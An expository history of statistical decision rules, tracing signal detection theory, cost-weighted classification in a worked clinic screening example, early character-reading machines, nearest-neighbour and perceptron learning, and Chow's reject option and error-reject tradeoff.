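Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, treated a person looking for a light signal against a uniform background as making a decision. Psychologists had long thought of a sensory threshold as a fixed property of the eye or ear, below which a person notices nothing. In Tanner and Swets's approach, later called signal detection theory, each trial produces some internal strength of evidence, which varies randomly even when the stimulus does not. The person chooses a cutoff and answers "yes" if the evidence exceeds it.

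The model usually has two overlapping bell curves, like the clinic's. Psychologists write d′ ("d prime") for the distance between their means in standard deviations, so the clinic's test has a d′ of 2. An experimenter can calculate both d′ and the cutoff from a person's answers. Someone who says "yes" on 16% of blank trials and 84% of signal trials has a d′ of 2 and a cutoff of 1.00. If a new payment scheme changes those rates to 27% and 92%, d′ stays at 2 but the cutoff falls to 0.60. The person sees no better but is more willing to say "yes". According to Ashby and Wenger, thousands of applications have confirmed that payments mostly change the cutoff, while the intensity of the signal mostly changes d′.

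Experimenters could use money to state costs exactly. They could not check a person's private experience directly, but they could make it profitable to report it accurately. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) calls this "validation by cupidity". The payments were typically a few cents, or even fractions of a cent.

People responded to these payments. In *The human use of information*, Swets and Birdsall (1956) repeatedly changed the priors and the values of the outcomes in tasks with more than two possible signals, to see whether observers would find the best new criteria. A highly simplified theory predicted the observers' earnings and the frequencies of their answers to within a few percent.

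Von Winterfeldt and Edwards cite later experiments, published in 1960 and 1961, in which people's cutoffs differed from the most profitable ones. The deviations tended to make the two answers more equally frequent. In other experiments, people's cutoffs lay between the one that earned the most money and the one that produced the fewest errors, which suggests that people value being right even when it earns them less.

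Real tasks can be harder than these. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy compares airport baggage screeners with radiologists reading mammograms. Bombs and tumours are rare, which favours a high cutoff, but missing one is disastrous, which favours a low cutoff. Landy cites evidence that people choose cutoffs badly when the priors are far from even. The clinic faces the same conflict between priors and costs, but it can calculate the expected cost of each cutoff.

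### When minimum risk beats maximum likelihood

The two rules are identical when the minimum-risk threshold for the likelihood ratio is 1, the threshold that the maximum-likelihood rule always uses. That happens when

c_FN × positive prior = c_FP × negative prior

Otherwise, they disagree about observations whose likelihood ratio lies between the two thresholds and agree about all the rest. Any difference in their average costs must come from the region of disagreement, D. At an observation x in that region, deciding "positive" adds c_FP P(−) p(x | −) to the average cost, and deciding "negative" adds c_FN P(+) p(x | +). The minimum-risk rule always takes the smaller of the two, so its gain over the maximum-likelihood rule is

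Gain = ∫ over D of | c_FP P(−) p(x | −) − c_FN P(+) p(x | +) | dx

The costs of correct decisions do not appear because they are the same for both rules. If the priors, likelihoods and costs are correct, the gain can be zero but never negative. It depends on how many cases fall where the two rules disagree and on how much the two expected costs differ there.

For the clinic, where one person in ten is ill and a false negative costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the two rules classify scores between 0.60 and 1.00 differently. Of every 1,000 people screened, about 112 score in this range, of whom 104 are healthy and 8 are ill. The maximum-likelihood rule classifies them all as healthy, which avoids 104 false positives at a cost of 1 each but misses 8 ill people at a cost of 20 each. Before rounding, the missed cases cost 52 more than the false positives would have. The average cost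 per person is 0.460 under the maximum-likelihood rule and 0.408 under the minimum-risk rule, so using the priors and costs saves 0.052, or 11%.

That saving is modest because the clinic's cost ratio is not far from 9, the value at which the rules coincide. Other ratios give very different results. The table also includes the cheaper of two policies that need no test, treating everybody as ill or sending everybody home:

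| Cost ratio c_FN/c_FP | Minimum-risk cutoff | Average cost, minimum risk | Average cost, maximum likelihood | Average cost, best policy without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.070 | 0.159 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.408 | 0.460 | 0.900 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 0.660 | 1.729 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | −1.36 | 0.861 | 16.0 | 0.900 |

At a ratio of 100, the maximum-likelihood rule has 2.6 times the cost of the minimum-risk rule and nearly twice the cost of treating everybody as ill without testing. In this example, testing with the maximum-likelihood rule is better than making the same decision for everyone only if the ratio is between about 1.7 and 48. The minimum-risk rule never does worse than making the same decision for everyone, because it can choose that decision at every score if doing so has the lowest cost.

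The gain also depends on the quality of the test. If the cost ratio stays at 20 but the classes' means are only 1 standard deviation apart, the two rules classify about 299 people in every 1,000 differently, and the gain is 0.145. The gain falls to 0.052 at the clinic's actual distance of 2, and to 0.006 at a distance of 4, where the rules classify only about 13 people in every 1,000 differently. As a percentage of the maximum-likelihood rule's cost, the gain falls less steeply, from 16% to 11% and then 9%. In absolute terms, therefore, taking unequal costs into account matters most when the test is poor.

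The gain disappears if no observation falls between the thresholds. Suppose the laboratory reports only whether the score was above or below 1. A score above 1 is 5.3 times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one, and a score below 1 is 0.19 times as probable. The thresholds of 0.45 and 1 both lie between these ratios, so both rules treat only people scoring above 1 as ill, at an average cost of 0.460. To benefit from taking costs into account, the clinic would need the actual score.

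### When using costs makes things worse

The comparison so far assumes that the clinic knows its prior. Suppose instead that it takes the prior from a study that recruited equal numbers of ill and healthy people. It then believes that half of its own patients are ill, when only a tenth are. Even with correct costs and arithmetic, the minimum-risk formula gives a cutoff of −0.50, which classifies 69% of healthy people as ill. The average cost is 0.634, 38% more than under the maximum-likelihood rule, which uses neither priors nor costs.

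The opposite omission is more expensive still. The most-probable-class rule uses the correct prior but counts all errors equally. Its cutoff is 2.10, so it overlooks more than half of the ill people:

| What the rule uses besides the likelihoods | Cutoff | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Priors and costs | 0.60 | 0.408 |
| Neither (maximum likelihood) | 1.00 | 0.460 |
| Costs only, with the prior set at one half | −0.50 | 0.634 |
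| Priors only (most probable class) | 2.10 | 1.095 |

The rarity of the disease multiplies the clinic's threshold by 9 and the severity of a false negative divides it by 20, so together they lower it only from 1 to 0.45. Making only one of these adjustments leaves the threshold proportionally much further from the right value than making neither.

If the positive class is instead more common and more costly to miss, both adjustments lower the threshold. Either one alone then brings the rule closer to the minimum-risk threshold and reduces the average cost.

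The clinic does not need to know the prior very precisely to benefit from the minimum-risk rule. If the true prior is 10% and the costs are right, the rule does better than the maximum-likelihood rule for any estimate of the prior between 4.8% and 21%. A count of 200 representative patients would give an estimate in that range more than 99% of the time. A count of 50 would give one outside it about one time in eight. The most dangerous mistake is to count the wrong patients, as in the research study, because a larger sample of the same kind would repeat the error.

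Wrong costs can cause a similar reversal. If the true cost ratio is 20 and the prior is right, the clinic beats the maximum-likelihood rule as long as its estimate of the ratio is between 9 and 49. Badly estimated likelihoods or posteriors can also reverse the advantage, since the formula then weights the correct costs by the wrong probabilities.

### Flat maxima

A range of 9 to 49 is wide for a quantity that people can only judge roughly. This tolerance for error has a general cause, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards examined because it threatened their own experiments. A person's expected earnings, plotted against the cutoff, form a curve that peaks at the best cutoff. The curve is often so flat near the peak that a person loses almost nothing by using a noticeably wrong cutoff. By their count, researchers had rediscovered such "flat maxima", with dismay, perhaps a dozen times.

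The gain formula shows why the clinic loses little by moving its cutoff slightly away from the best value. The move changes its decision only for people about whom the two decisions cost nearly the same. Moving the cutoff twice as far changes about twice as many decisions and about doubles the average extra cost of each, so the total extra cost is about four times as large. A cutoff of 0.80 instead of 0.60 costs the clinic an extra 0.012 per person, and a cutoff of 1.00 costs an extra 0.052.

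Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated the effect of a misplaced cutoff in a yes-no task in which a person listens for a tone in noise. Signal and noise are equally likely, and the person earns one cent for each correct answer and nothing for an error. They found that a cutoff one standard deviation from the best one reduces expected earnings by about 10% or less, whatever d′ is. The exact figure for a d′ of 2 is slightly higher, at 12%.

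They also considered a person whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who should answer "yes" above one half. Setting the threshold anywhere between one quarter and three quarters reduces this person's expected earnings by no more than about 8%. A threshold of one quarter would be right if a false negative were three times as bad as a false positive, so a person can misjudge the cost ratio by a factor of three and lose little pay. Even someone who picks a new threshold at random on every trial loses only about 11%.

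This explains some of what psychologists had observed. People who would earn only a fraction of a cent more per trial with a better cutoff have little reason to look for it, and may prefer to be right more often. It also weakens part of Swets and Birdsall's evidence. People can earn within a few percent of the maximum even if their cutoff is well off, so earnings alone are weak evidence of whether they found the best criteria. The frequencies of their answers are better evidence, because they change much more when the cutoff moves.

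Von Winterfeldt and Edwards drew a broad conclusion, that exact values of probabilities and payoffs are unimportant. They thought this should disconcert anyone who wants to use decision theory, and joked about ordering two steins of hemlock. For the clinic's problem it is mostly good news. Suppose that the true cost ratio is 20 and that the clinic believes something else:

| Cost ratio the clinic believes | Cutoff | Average cost | Increase over the minimum |
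|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.840 | 106% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.624 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.447 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.408 | none |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.441 | 8% |
| 100 | −0.20 | 0.550 | 35% |
| 200 | −0.55 | 0.649 | 59% |

Misjudging the ratio of the two error costs by a factor of two in either direction adds less than 10% to the average cost. Doctors who cannot agree whether an overlooked illness is 15 or 30 times as bad as a needless treatment can therefore choose a figure in between. An error of a factor of ten, however, can double the average cost.

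### How flat is flat?

The 10% figure for a cutoff one standard deviation off depends on what it is a percentage of. With a d′ of 2, a person listening for tones is right 84% of the time at the best cutoff and 74% of the time at a cutoff one standard deviation away, so errors rise from 16% to 26% of trials. Earnings fall by 12% if the listener earns a cent for each correct answer. The same decisions would change the total by the same amount of money if the listener instead paid a cent for each error, but that would be a 65% increase in cost.

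The clinic's accounts show the same effect. Raising its cutoff by one standard deviation, from 0.60 to 1.60, increases its average cost by 81%. If the clinic instead credited itself with 20 for every ill person it detected and 1 for every healthy person it sent home, the same mistake would reduce its average earnings by 13%. Changing the starting point like this alters no decision, but it can make the same loss look large or small.

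Von Winterfeldt and Edwards partly allowed for this. They pointed out that a person who ignores the tones and flips a coin is right half the time, so careful listening can add at most the difference between that and the best possible score. In the example, listening raises the expected earnings from 0.50 to 0.84 cents, and the misplaced cutoff loses 0.10 of that 0.34-cent gain, or 30%. They suggested measuring how far a person falls short with this kind of rescaled percentage. They also conceded that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a lot of money.

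Flatness also depends on how well the test separates the classes. For a cutoff that is wrong by a fixed distance, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found the steepest curves at middling values of d′, between about 2 and 3. When the classes overlap almost completely, no cutoff is much better than another, and when they hardly overlap, few people score near the cutoff. The clinic's gain over the maximum-likelihood rule, by contrast, fell steadily as the test improved, because the two rules' cutoffs moved closer together. They differ by 0.80 standard deviations when the means are 1 standard deviation apart, by 0.40 when the means are 2 apart, and by 0.20 when they are 4 apart. A given error in the cost ratio also moves the cutoff less when the test separates the classes well.

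The tolerance matters most at extreme cost ratios, where it becomes lopsided. At a true ratio of 100, assuming 50 adds only 8% to the average cost, and assuming 200 adds only 5%. But the maximum-likelihood rule behaves as if the ratio were 9, which is wrong by a factor of eleven, so its average cost is 2.6 times the minimum. At a true ratio of 1,000, assuming 100 more than doubles the average cost, while assuming 10,000 adds only 4%. The effects differ because overestimating the harm of a false negative can at worst lead the clinic to treat everybody as ill, at a cost of 0.90 per person, while underestimating it can lead the clinic to send ill people home, at a cost of 1,000 each. When a cost is very large and very uncertain, the clinic should therefore prefer a guess that is too high.

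## Character-reading machines and rules learned from samples, 1957–1967

Unlike a radar receiver, a machine that reads printed characters has to distinguish ten or more characters. Much of its noise comes from deteriorating print, and no physical theory gives the probabilities for that noise. In 1957 C. K. Chow designed the minimum-risk machine for this problem. His design requires the likelihood of the observation under every character. Over the next ten years, researchers who could not obtain these likelihoods looked for rules that a machine could learn from labelled samples. Most of the rules they found counted errors without weighting them by cost.

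### Chow's three-stage machine

Businesses in the 1950s wanted machines that could read cheques and other documents without a typist. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), written at the Burroughs Corporation, considered a reader for digits and symbols printed in magnetic ink. The document passes a permanent magnet, which magnetizes the ink, and then a read head, whose voltage changes as the amount of ink beneath it changes. A delay line stores the voltage briefly so the machine can sample it at many points at once. These samples are the observation x. Each character has a perfect signal, the list of voltages that flawless printing and noiseless circuits would produce.

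The simplest recognizer multiplies x term by term with each character's perfect signal, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of that signal so that characters with strong signals have no advantage. It then picks the character with the highest result. This "correlation network" makes no mistakes when the signal is perfect, but it can make them when print is damaged or circuits are noisy. Chow wanted the machine with the lowest expected cost under known noise, and he took the method from Wald and from Van Meter and Middleton's work on radio reception.

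Chow's costs cover every combination of true character and decision, including the decision to reject a character as unreadable. For each character, a misreading costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct reading. Chow expected misreadings to cost much more than rejections, because undetected errors are the most serious concern in designing a character-reading machine.

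The machine works in three stages:

1. A separate circuit for each character j computes the likelihood p(x | j).
2. A separate channel for each decision a weights the likelihoods by priors and costs and adds them up: X(a) = Σⱼ C(a, j) P(j) p(x | j).
3. A comparison circuit finds the smallest X(a) and makes that decision.

By Bayes' theorem, X(a) is the conditional risk of decision a multiplied by p(x). Since p(x) is the same in every channel, the decision with the smallest output also has the lowest conditional risk, so the machine does not need to compute posterior probabilities.

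Costs enter only the second stage because the likelihoods describe how ink and circuits behave, which does not depend on how an error affects a customer's account. If a bank decides that misreading an amount is twice as harmful as it had thought, an engineer can change the multipliers in the second stage and leave the first alone. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's radar receiver is divided the same way but has only one operating level to set. For the fourteen-character magnetic-ink font that American banks adopted, Chow's second stage would need fifteen channels with fourteen multipliers each, or 210 numbers.

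The priors also enter at the second stage, so they could change from one position on the page to the next. The National Bureau of Standards' 1961 survey, *Automatic Character Recognition*, gives an example of how this would help. No English word contains the letters "acoui", so a machine that reads this sequence should replace the "o" with a "q". In Chow's terms, the neighbouring letters raise the prior of "q" at that position without changing the likelihoods.

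### A four, a nine and an asterisk

If all misreadings cost the same, the character channels in the second stage need only the priors. Chow's reason for going beyond the priors was that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. He did not explain why, but a nine in place of a four gives a plausible wrong amount, while an asterisk in the middle of an amount is visibly a mistake.

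Suppose that a smudged character has posterior probabilities of 0.45 for a four, 0.40 for a nine and 0.15 for an asterisk. Reading a digit as an asterisk costs 2, and any other misreading costs 10:

| Decision | Cost if four | Cost if nine | Cost if asterisk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "four" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| "nine" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| "asterisk" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |

Although the asterisk is the least probable character, printing it is the best decision by a wide margin. This decision is wrong 85% of the time, but each of those errors has a low cost. It remains best until the cost of reading a digit as an asterisk reaches about 6.5.

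If the three characters were equally common, a machine that used only the likelihoods would print "four", at more than three times the expected cost. For a clear four, with a posterior probability of 0.98 for four and 0.01 for each of the other two characters, the expected costs are 0.2 for "four" and about 2 for "asterisk", so all the rules give "four".

In this example, the asterisk is a makeshift way of declining to read the character. Chow's machine would reject the character instead if rejection had a cost below 1.7.

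### What working machines did

Chow's design needs a likelihood for every character. He worked out the case in which the noise in each voltage is independent and normally distributed. The likelihood then depends on the squared differences between the observed and perfect voltages, each divided by the variance of that voltage's noise. Even in this simple case, with fourteen characters and, say, fifty voltages for each, an engineer must estimate 700 averages and 700 variances. If the noise in different voltages is correlated, there are another 17,150 covariances to estimate.

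Chow admitted that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to obtain, but he thought good performance justified the expense. He also acknowledged that the best machine might often cost too much to build, and offered it as an ideal on which designers could model practical circuits.

Holt (1968), in *Comparative Religion in Character Recognition Machines*, described the readers that companies had built. Companies had probably produced more than 700 single-head magnetic-ink readers, which resembled Chow's simple correlation network. In these readers, a delay line fed one summing circuit per character, and the machine chose the character whose circuit gave the "best match". Control Data's 915 page reader also used best match, but read printed text with optical sensors. IBM's 1419, which scanned cheques with a column of about thirty magnetic heads, used a tree of logical tests instead.

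Best match is the maximum-likelihood rule if the noise is normal, independent and equally strong in every voltage, and the perfect signals have equal lengths. With such noise, the most likely character is the one whose perfect signal is closest to x. When the perfect signals also have equal lengths, the closest one has the highest correlation with x. If either condition fails, the two rules can choose different characters.

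Holt describes no machine that treats one misreading as worse than another, though he notes that details of commercial machines were often unavailable. But Ashok Agrawala, who reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), wrote that early character readers relied on ad hoc techniques and did not use the theoretical advances. The National Bureau of Standards found that engineering had generally mattered more than research on recognition logic in developing these machines. Buyers did consider the cost of rejected characters, which is different from one misreading costing more than another. The survey relates reject rates to the point at which a reader pays for itself.

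Designers had good reason to neglect the cost matrix, because they could change the characters instead. The American Bankers Association recommended magnetic ink in 1956, and the banks' font gave digits highly stylized shapes that machines could easily tell apart. As in the clinic's screening test, accounting for unequal costs helps less when the classes are easier to separate. Chow described the extreme case, in which the noise is strictly limited and every character can produce some voltages that no other character can. A machine that reads only these voltages and rejects all others makes no errors, so the relative costs of misreadings do not matter. He too suggested improving the characters' style and controlling the printing to make a reliable machine easier to build.

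### Highleyman fits boundaries to samples

Engineers cannot redesign handwriting in this way. In the early 1960s, telephone operators in the United States recorded long-distance calls on handwritten tickets, which other workers copied onto punch cards for billing. In *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis*, Highleyman (2017) recalls that Bell Telephone Laboratories assigned him to build a machine to read the tickets. His scanner converted each digit into a 12-by-12 grid of ones and zeros. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible grids, so nobody could count how often each digit produces each one.

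One alternative was to learn a decision rule from labelled samples. *Recognition of sloppy, hand-printed characters* (1960) describes a method that applies a set of tests to a hand-printed capital letter, then makes a single decision based on labelled letters it processed earlier. Highleyman's *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition* (1962) instead fixes the form of the class boundaries and uses samples to position them.

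A linear decision function places a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line, between each pair of classes. Highleyman needed 45 hyperplanes to separate every pair of the ten digits. For each hyperplane, the machine computes a weighted sum of the 144 cells, and the sign of the sum eliminates one of the two digits. The machine chooses the digit that survives all nine of its comparisons. An inexpensive network of resistors can compute each sum, which mattered because the machine could not include a computer. Highleyman also proved that for any rule that picks the nearest of a set of reference patterns, some linear decision function does at least as well.

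He defined the best linear decision function as the one with the lowest expected loss, so his theory allowed for unequal costs and treated the fewest errors as a special case. Samples can supply an estimate of this loss. If a rule d assigns decision d(xᵢ) to sample i, whose true class is jᵢ, its average cost on n samples is

(1/n) Σᵢ C(d(xᵢ), jᵢ)

This average replaces the integral over likelihoods in the definition of a rule's expected cost. Computing it requires no model of the noise, and no separate priors if the classes appear in the sample in the same proportions as in use. A designer can adjust the hyperplanes to make the average as low as possible.

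In the experiment, however, Highleyman counted all errors equally. He collected digits from fifty people and used half of the samples for design. For each pair of digits, he adjusted the hyperplane's coefficients step by step to minimize the number of misidentified digits. The machine identified 73% of the other half correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have read a seven-digit telephone number correctly only about one time in nine. Bell Laboratories ended the project.

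Highleyman later blamed a lack of computing power and reliable algorithms, but the small sample was probably a large part of the problem too. If each person printed each digit once, he had only about 50 design samples to place each hyperplane, which has 145 adjustable coefficients. A hyperplane with that many coefficients can completely separate 50 points under any labeling, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Success on the design samples would therefore have been a poor guide to success on new ones.

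Unequal costs would have made little difference to such a fit. If correct decisions cost nothing, every boundary that makes no errors on the design samples has the same average cost on them, zero, whatever the errors cost. Costs matter when the design samples overlap, or when the designer also estimates how often new samples will fall on the wrong side.

Munson, Duda and Hart experimented with Highleyman's samples and reached a similar view of their size, calling for data sets with hundreds or even thousands of samples in each class. Ho and Agrawala (1968), who quote them in *On Pattern Classification Algorithms*, thought that collecting and converting real data was often the main cost of a classification project.

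### Estimating the likelihood ratio from neighbours

Designers can also use samples to estimate the likelihoods themselves. The usual approach was to assume normal distributions and estimate their means and covariances, which can give very bad results if the true distributions are far from normal. In *Discriminatory Analysis, Nonparametric Discrimination*, a 1951 report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, Fix and Hodges looked for a method that did not assume any particular family of distributions.

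Fix and Hodges started from the rule that compares the likelihood ratio with a constant c, and noted that the choice of c depends on the relative importance of the two errors. One of the two widely advocated choices was c = 1, which gives the maximum-likelihood rule. They did not recommend a value, but took c as given and tried to estimate the ratio.

The density at x is roughly the proportion of a class's samples that fall in a small region around x, divided by the size of the region. If the region is too small, it contains too few samples for a reliable proportion. If it is too large, it includes places where the density is quite different. Fix and Hodges let the data set the size. They pooled the samples from both classes and took the k that were nearest to x. Suppose that M of these neighbours come from the m samples of the positive class, and N from the n samples of the negative class.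 The region is the same for both classes, so its size cancels in the ratio, and the rule decides "positive" when

M/m > c × N/n

Fix and Hodges proved that this rule almost always agrees with the true likelihood-ratio rule when the samples are large enough. The densities must satisfy mild conditions such as continuity, and k must grow with the sample sizes, but more slowly. The result holds for any positive c, so it covers unequal costs.

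The clinic's threshold for the likelihood ratio is 0.45. If it has records of 100 ill and 100 healthy people and looks at the 15 whose scores are nearest to a new person's, it should decide "ill" when at least 5 of them are ill. A majority vote would require 8. If the clinic instead has 200 representative records, 20 from ill people and 180 from healthy people, the formula becomes M > 0.05N, and a single ill neighbour among the 15 is enough to decide "ill".

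With 15 neighbours, the lowest proportion above zero is 1/15, or 0.067, which already exceeds the clinic's probability threshold of 0.048. A single record can therefore change the decision, which makes the rule very sensitive to chance. To distinguish a posterior of 0.03 from one of 0.06, the clinic would need many more neighbours, and therefore many more records. Unequal costs often move the threshold towards 0 or 1, where a proportion based on a few neighbours estimates the posterior only crudely.

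In a second report, in 1952, Fix and Hodges studied small samples. They took equally large samples from both classes and assigned each new observation to the class of most of its neighbours, which is the same as setting c to 1.

### Perceptrons learn from errors

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simplified model of a brain, learned to distinguish visual patterns. *Perceptron Simulation Experiments* (Rosenblatt, 1960) describes simulations of it on an IBM 704 computer. Points on an artificial retina connect at random to "association units", each of which has an adjustable value and becomes active if it receives a strong enough signal. The perceptron gives one response if the values of the active units add up to a positive number and the other if the total is negative.

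During training in the simplest system, the values of the active units rise when the perceptron gives the first response and fall when it gives the second. The experimenter can force the correct response, so that the values come to favour it. Rosenblatt suggested measures of success such as the percentage of correct decisions, which counts all errors equally.

In a common later version, the values change only after a wrong answer. *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, describes perceptron training as a search that uses feedback from its own results. If some setting of the values separates the training samples completely, the search finds such a setting and stops. As with Highleyman's hyperplanes, unequal costs then do not affect which boundary it finds.

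If the classes overlap, there are always more errors to correct. Suppose the clinic applies a simplified form of the method to its cutoff alone, lowering it slightly after every false negative and raising it by the same amount after every false positive. The cutoff hovers around the score at which the two kinds of error are equally frequent. With one person in ten ill, that score is about 1.72, and the clinic overlooks 39% of ill people. The average cost is 0.82 per person, twice the minimum of 0.41.

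The perceptron saves memory because it does not need to keep its training samples. But the values it learns define one boundary and provide no estimate of how probable each class is, so the clinic cannot use them to calculate a new cutoff if the costs change.

### The nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour rule does no training. It keeps every sample and gives a new observation the class of the most similar one. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with enough samples the rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible.

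In a two-class problem, suppose an observation x has posterior probability p of belonging to the positive class. As the number of samples grows, the nearest sample comes arbitrarily close to x, so under mild conditions it has nearly the same posterior. Its class then behaves like an independent draw with the same probabilities as the class of x. The nearest-neighbor rule errs when the two classes differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) in the limit.

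The most-probable-class rule errs at x with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p. In terms of r, the nearest-neighbour rule errs with probability 2r(1 − r). Let R* be the average of r over all observations, which is the lowest possible error rate. Because the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, the nearest-neighbour rule's long-run error rate R satisfies

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

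For the clinic, R* is 7.0%, so R cannot exceed 13.0%, and it is actually 10.6%. With M classes, the upper limit on R is R*(2 − M R*/(M − 1)). If the lowest possible error rate for a digit reader is 5%, its nearest-neighbour error rate is therefore at most 9.7%.

These results apply to an unlimited number of samples. In one of Cover and Hart's examples, with a single measurement, the error rate with n samples is 1/3 + 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so ten samples are enough to come within one percentage point of the limit. Images usually need far more samples, because even the nearest of a few hundred 144-cell grids may look quite different from the digit being classified.

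Cover and Hart defined the Bayes risk for a general loss matrix, but proved their bound only for the case in which every error costs 1. The factor of two does not survive unequal costs. At x, the nearest-neighbour rule has an expected cost of

p(1 − p)(c_FP + c_FN)

because a false negative and a false positive are equally probable there. The minimum-risk rule has an expected cost of p c_FN or (1 − p) c_FP, whichever is smaller. Dividing the first expression by the second gives a ratio of at most 1 + c_FN/c_FP when a false negative is the more expensive error. This is 2 for equal costs but 21 for the clinic.

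The ratio approaches 21 for people who are almost certainly ill. The minimum-risk rule treats them all as ill, so its only errors are occasional false positives, which cost 1 each. The nearest-neighbour rule makes as many false positives, but it also makes false negatives, which cost 20 each, when an ill person's nearest neighbour is healthy.

The nearest-neighbour rule has a long-run average cost of 1.11 per person screened, 2.7 times the minimum. It misses 53% of ill people and costs more than treating everyone as ill without a test, which has an average cost of 0.90. A rule that comes close to the lowest error rate can therefore be a bad choice when the errors have very different costs. Using more neighbours and comparing their proportions with a threshold based on the costs, as Fix and Hodges did in 1951, avoids this problem.

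### How much an imperfect posterior can cost

The clinic can estimate the posterior from the proportion of ill people among neighbouring records or by putting fitted likelihoods into Bayes' theorem, but neither estimate is exact. If the clinic treats the estimate as exact, its average cost will exceed the Bayes risk, though the excess has a simple upper limit.

Write p for the true posterior at x, q for the estimate, and t for the probability threshold c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). The clinic decides "positive" when q > t, while the minimum-risk rule does so when p > t. If both are on the same side of t, the decisions agree and the estimate costs nothing extra. If they are on opposite sides, the clinic pays the difference between the two decisions' expected costs:

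| p c_FN − (1 − p) c_FP | = (c_FP + c_FN) | p − t |

In that case t lies between p and q, so the distance from p to t is no greater than the distance from p to q. The extra cost at x is therefore at most (c_FP + c_FN)|p − q|. The same limit holds trivially where the decisions agree. Averaging over all observations gives

average cost − Bayes risk ≤ (c_FP + c_FN) × average of |p − q|

If a method's estimated posteriors approach the true ones in this average sense, its risk therefore approaches the Bayes risk, whatever the costs. The clinic can estimate the posteriors once and use them with any cost ratio, but it cannot reuse a perceptron's boundary in this way.

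The limit is often far above the actual loss. If the clinic's estimates are all too low by 0.01, the formula limits the excess to 21 × 0.01 = 0.21, or half the Bayes risk, but the cutoff moves only from 0.60 to 0.70 and the average cost rises by 0.003. This is another of von Winterfeldt and Edwards's flat maxima, where a small shift from the best cutoff raises the average cost only slightly.

The loss can come close to the limit if many people have posteriors near the threshold. Suppose a crude test gives everybody in some group a posterior of 0.060, but the clinic estimates it as 0.047, just below its threshold. The clinic then sends the whole group home, at an extra loss of 0.26 per person, close to the limit of 0.27.

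A version of the argument also covers character readers, which have several classes. The extra expected cost at x is at most the largest difference between two entries in the same column of the cost matrix, multiplied by the sum of the absolute errors in the posteriors. In the example of the four, the nine and the asterisk, the largest difference is 10, so if the absolute errors in the three posteriors add up to 0.05, a wrong decision adds at most 0.5 to the expected cost.

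Even small errors in the posteriors can matter when the costs are very unequal. If a false negative costs 1,000 times as much as a false positive, an average error of 0.001 can raise the average cost per person by up to about 1.0, which is more than the 0.90 average cost of treating everybody as ill. The threshold is also about 0.001, so the clinic would need thousands of comparable records to tell whether a person's probability is above or below it.

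## Declining to decide: the reject option from 1970 to language models

A clinic that cannot tell which side of its threshold a person falls on can order a second test instead of guessing, just as a bank can hand a smudged cheque to a clerk. This is the reject option, a further decision that assigns no class and has its own cost. Chow's 1957 character reader already included this option. In 1970 Chow worked out how many errors each rejection prevents, and since 2025 researchers have used the same arithmetic to score language models, which often guess when they do not know the answer.

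### The rejection threshold

Suppose every error costs W_m, every rejection W_r and every correct answer W_c, with rejection costing more than a correct answer but less than an error. If the most probable class has posterior m, choosing it has an expected cost of m W_c + (1 − m) W_m. Rejecting costs W_r whatever the true class is. Choosing the class is therefore cheaper when

m > (W_m − W_r) / (W_m − W_c)

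Suppose a misread character costs a bank 10, having a clerk read it costs 1, and a correct machine reading costs nothing. The machine should then accept its most probable reading only when the posterior probability of that reading exceeds 0.9. With two classes, the higher posterior is always at least one half, so the rule never rejects a character if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

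### How many errors a rejection prevents

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, relates the error rate of the optimum rejection rule to its rejection rate. It starts from the fact that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

Write k for the relative cost of a rejection, (W_r − W_c)/(W_m − W_c), so that the rule accepts a class when its posterior exceeds 1 − k. If k falls slightly, the machine also rejects cases whose top posterior is just above 1 − k. About a fraction k of these would have been errors, and the rest would have been correct. Each extra rejection therefore removes about k errors. Adding up these small changes gives the error rate E from the reject rate R:

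E(k) = −∫₀ᵏ s dR(s)

The minus sign is there because R falls as rejection becomes more expensive. Both rates are shares of all cases, including the rejected ones.

One of Chow's worked examples has two equally common normal classes with the same spread. The clinic's two bell curves fit this description if half the people are ill and all errors count equally:

| Posterior required | Rejected | Errors, as a share of everyone | Errors, as a share of those classified |
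|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.6 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Rejecting the first 10% of people lowers the error rate by 4.4 percentage points. Raising the requirement from 0.9 to 0.95 rejects another 15% of people but lowers the error rate by only 1.1 points. Chow thought this matched engineers' experience that the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

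The formula also lets a designer estimate errors by counting rejections, which a machine can do automatically, instead of having somebody check documents by hand. When the required posterior rises from 0.6 to 0.7, rejections rise by 10.7 percentage points. The newly rejected people each had a 30% to 40% chance of being misclassified, so errors must fall by between 3.2 and 4.3 points. The table shows a fall of 3.8.

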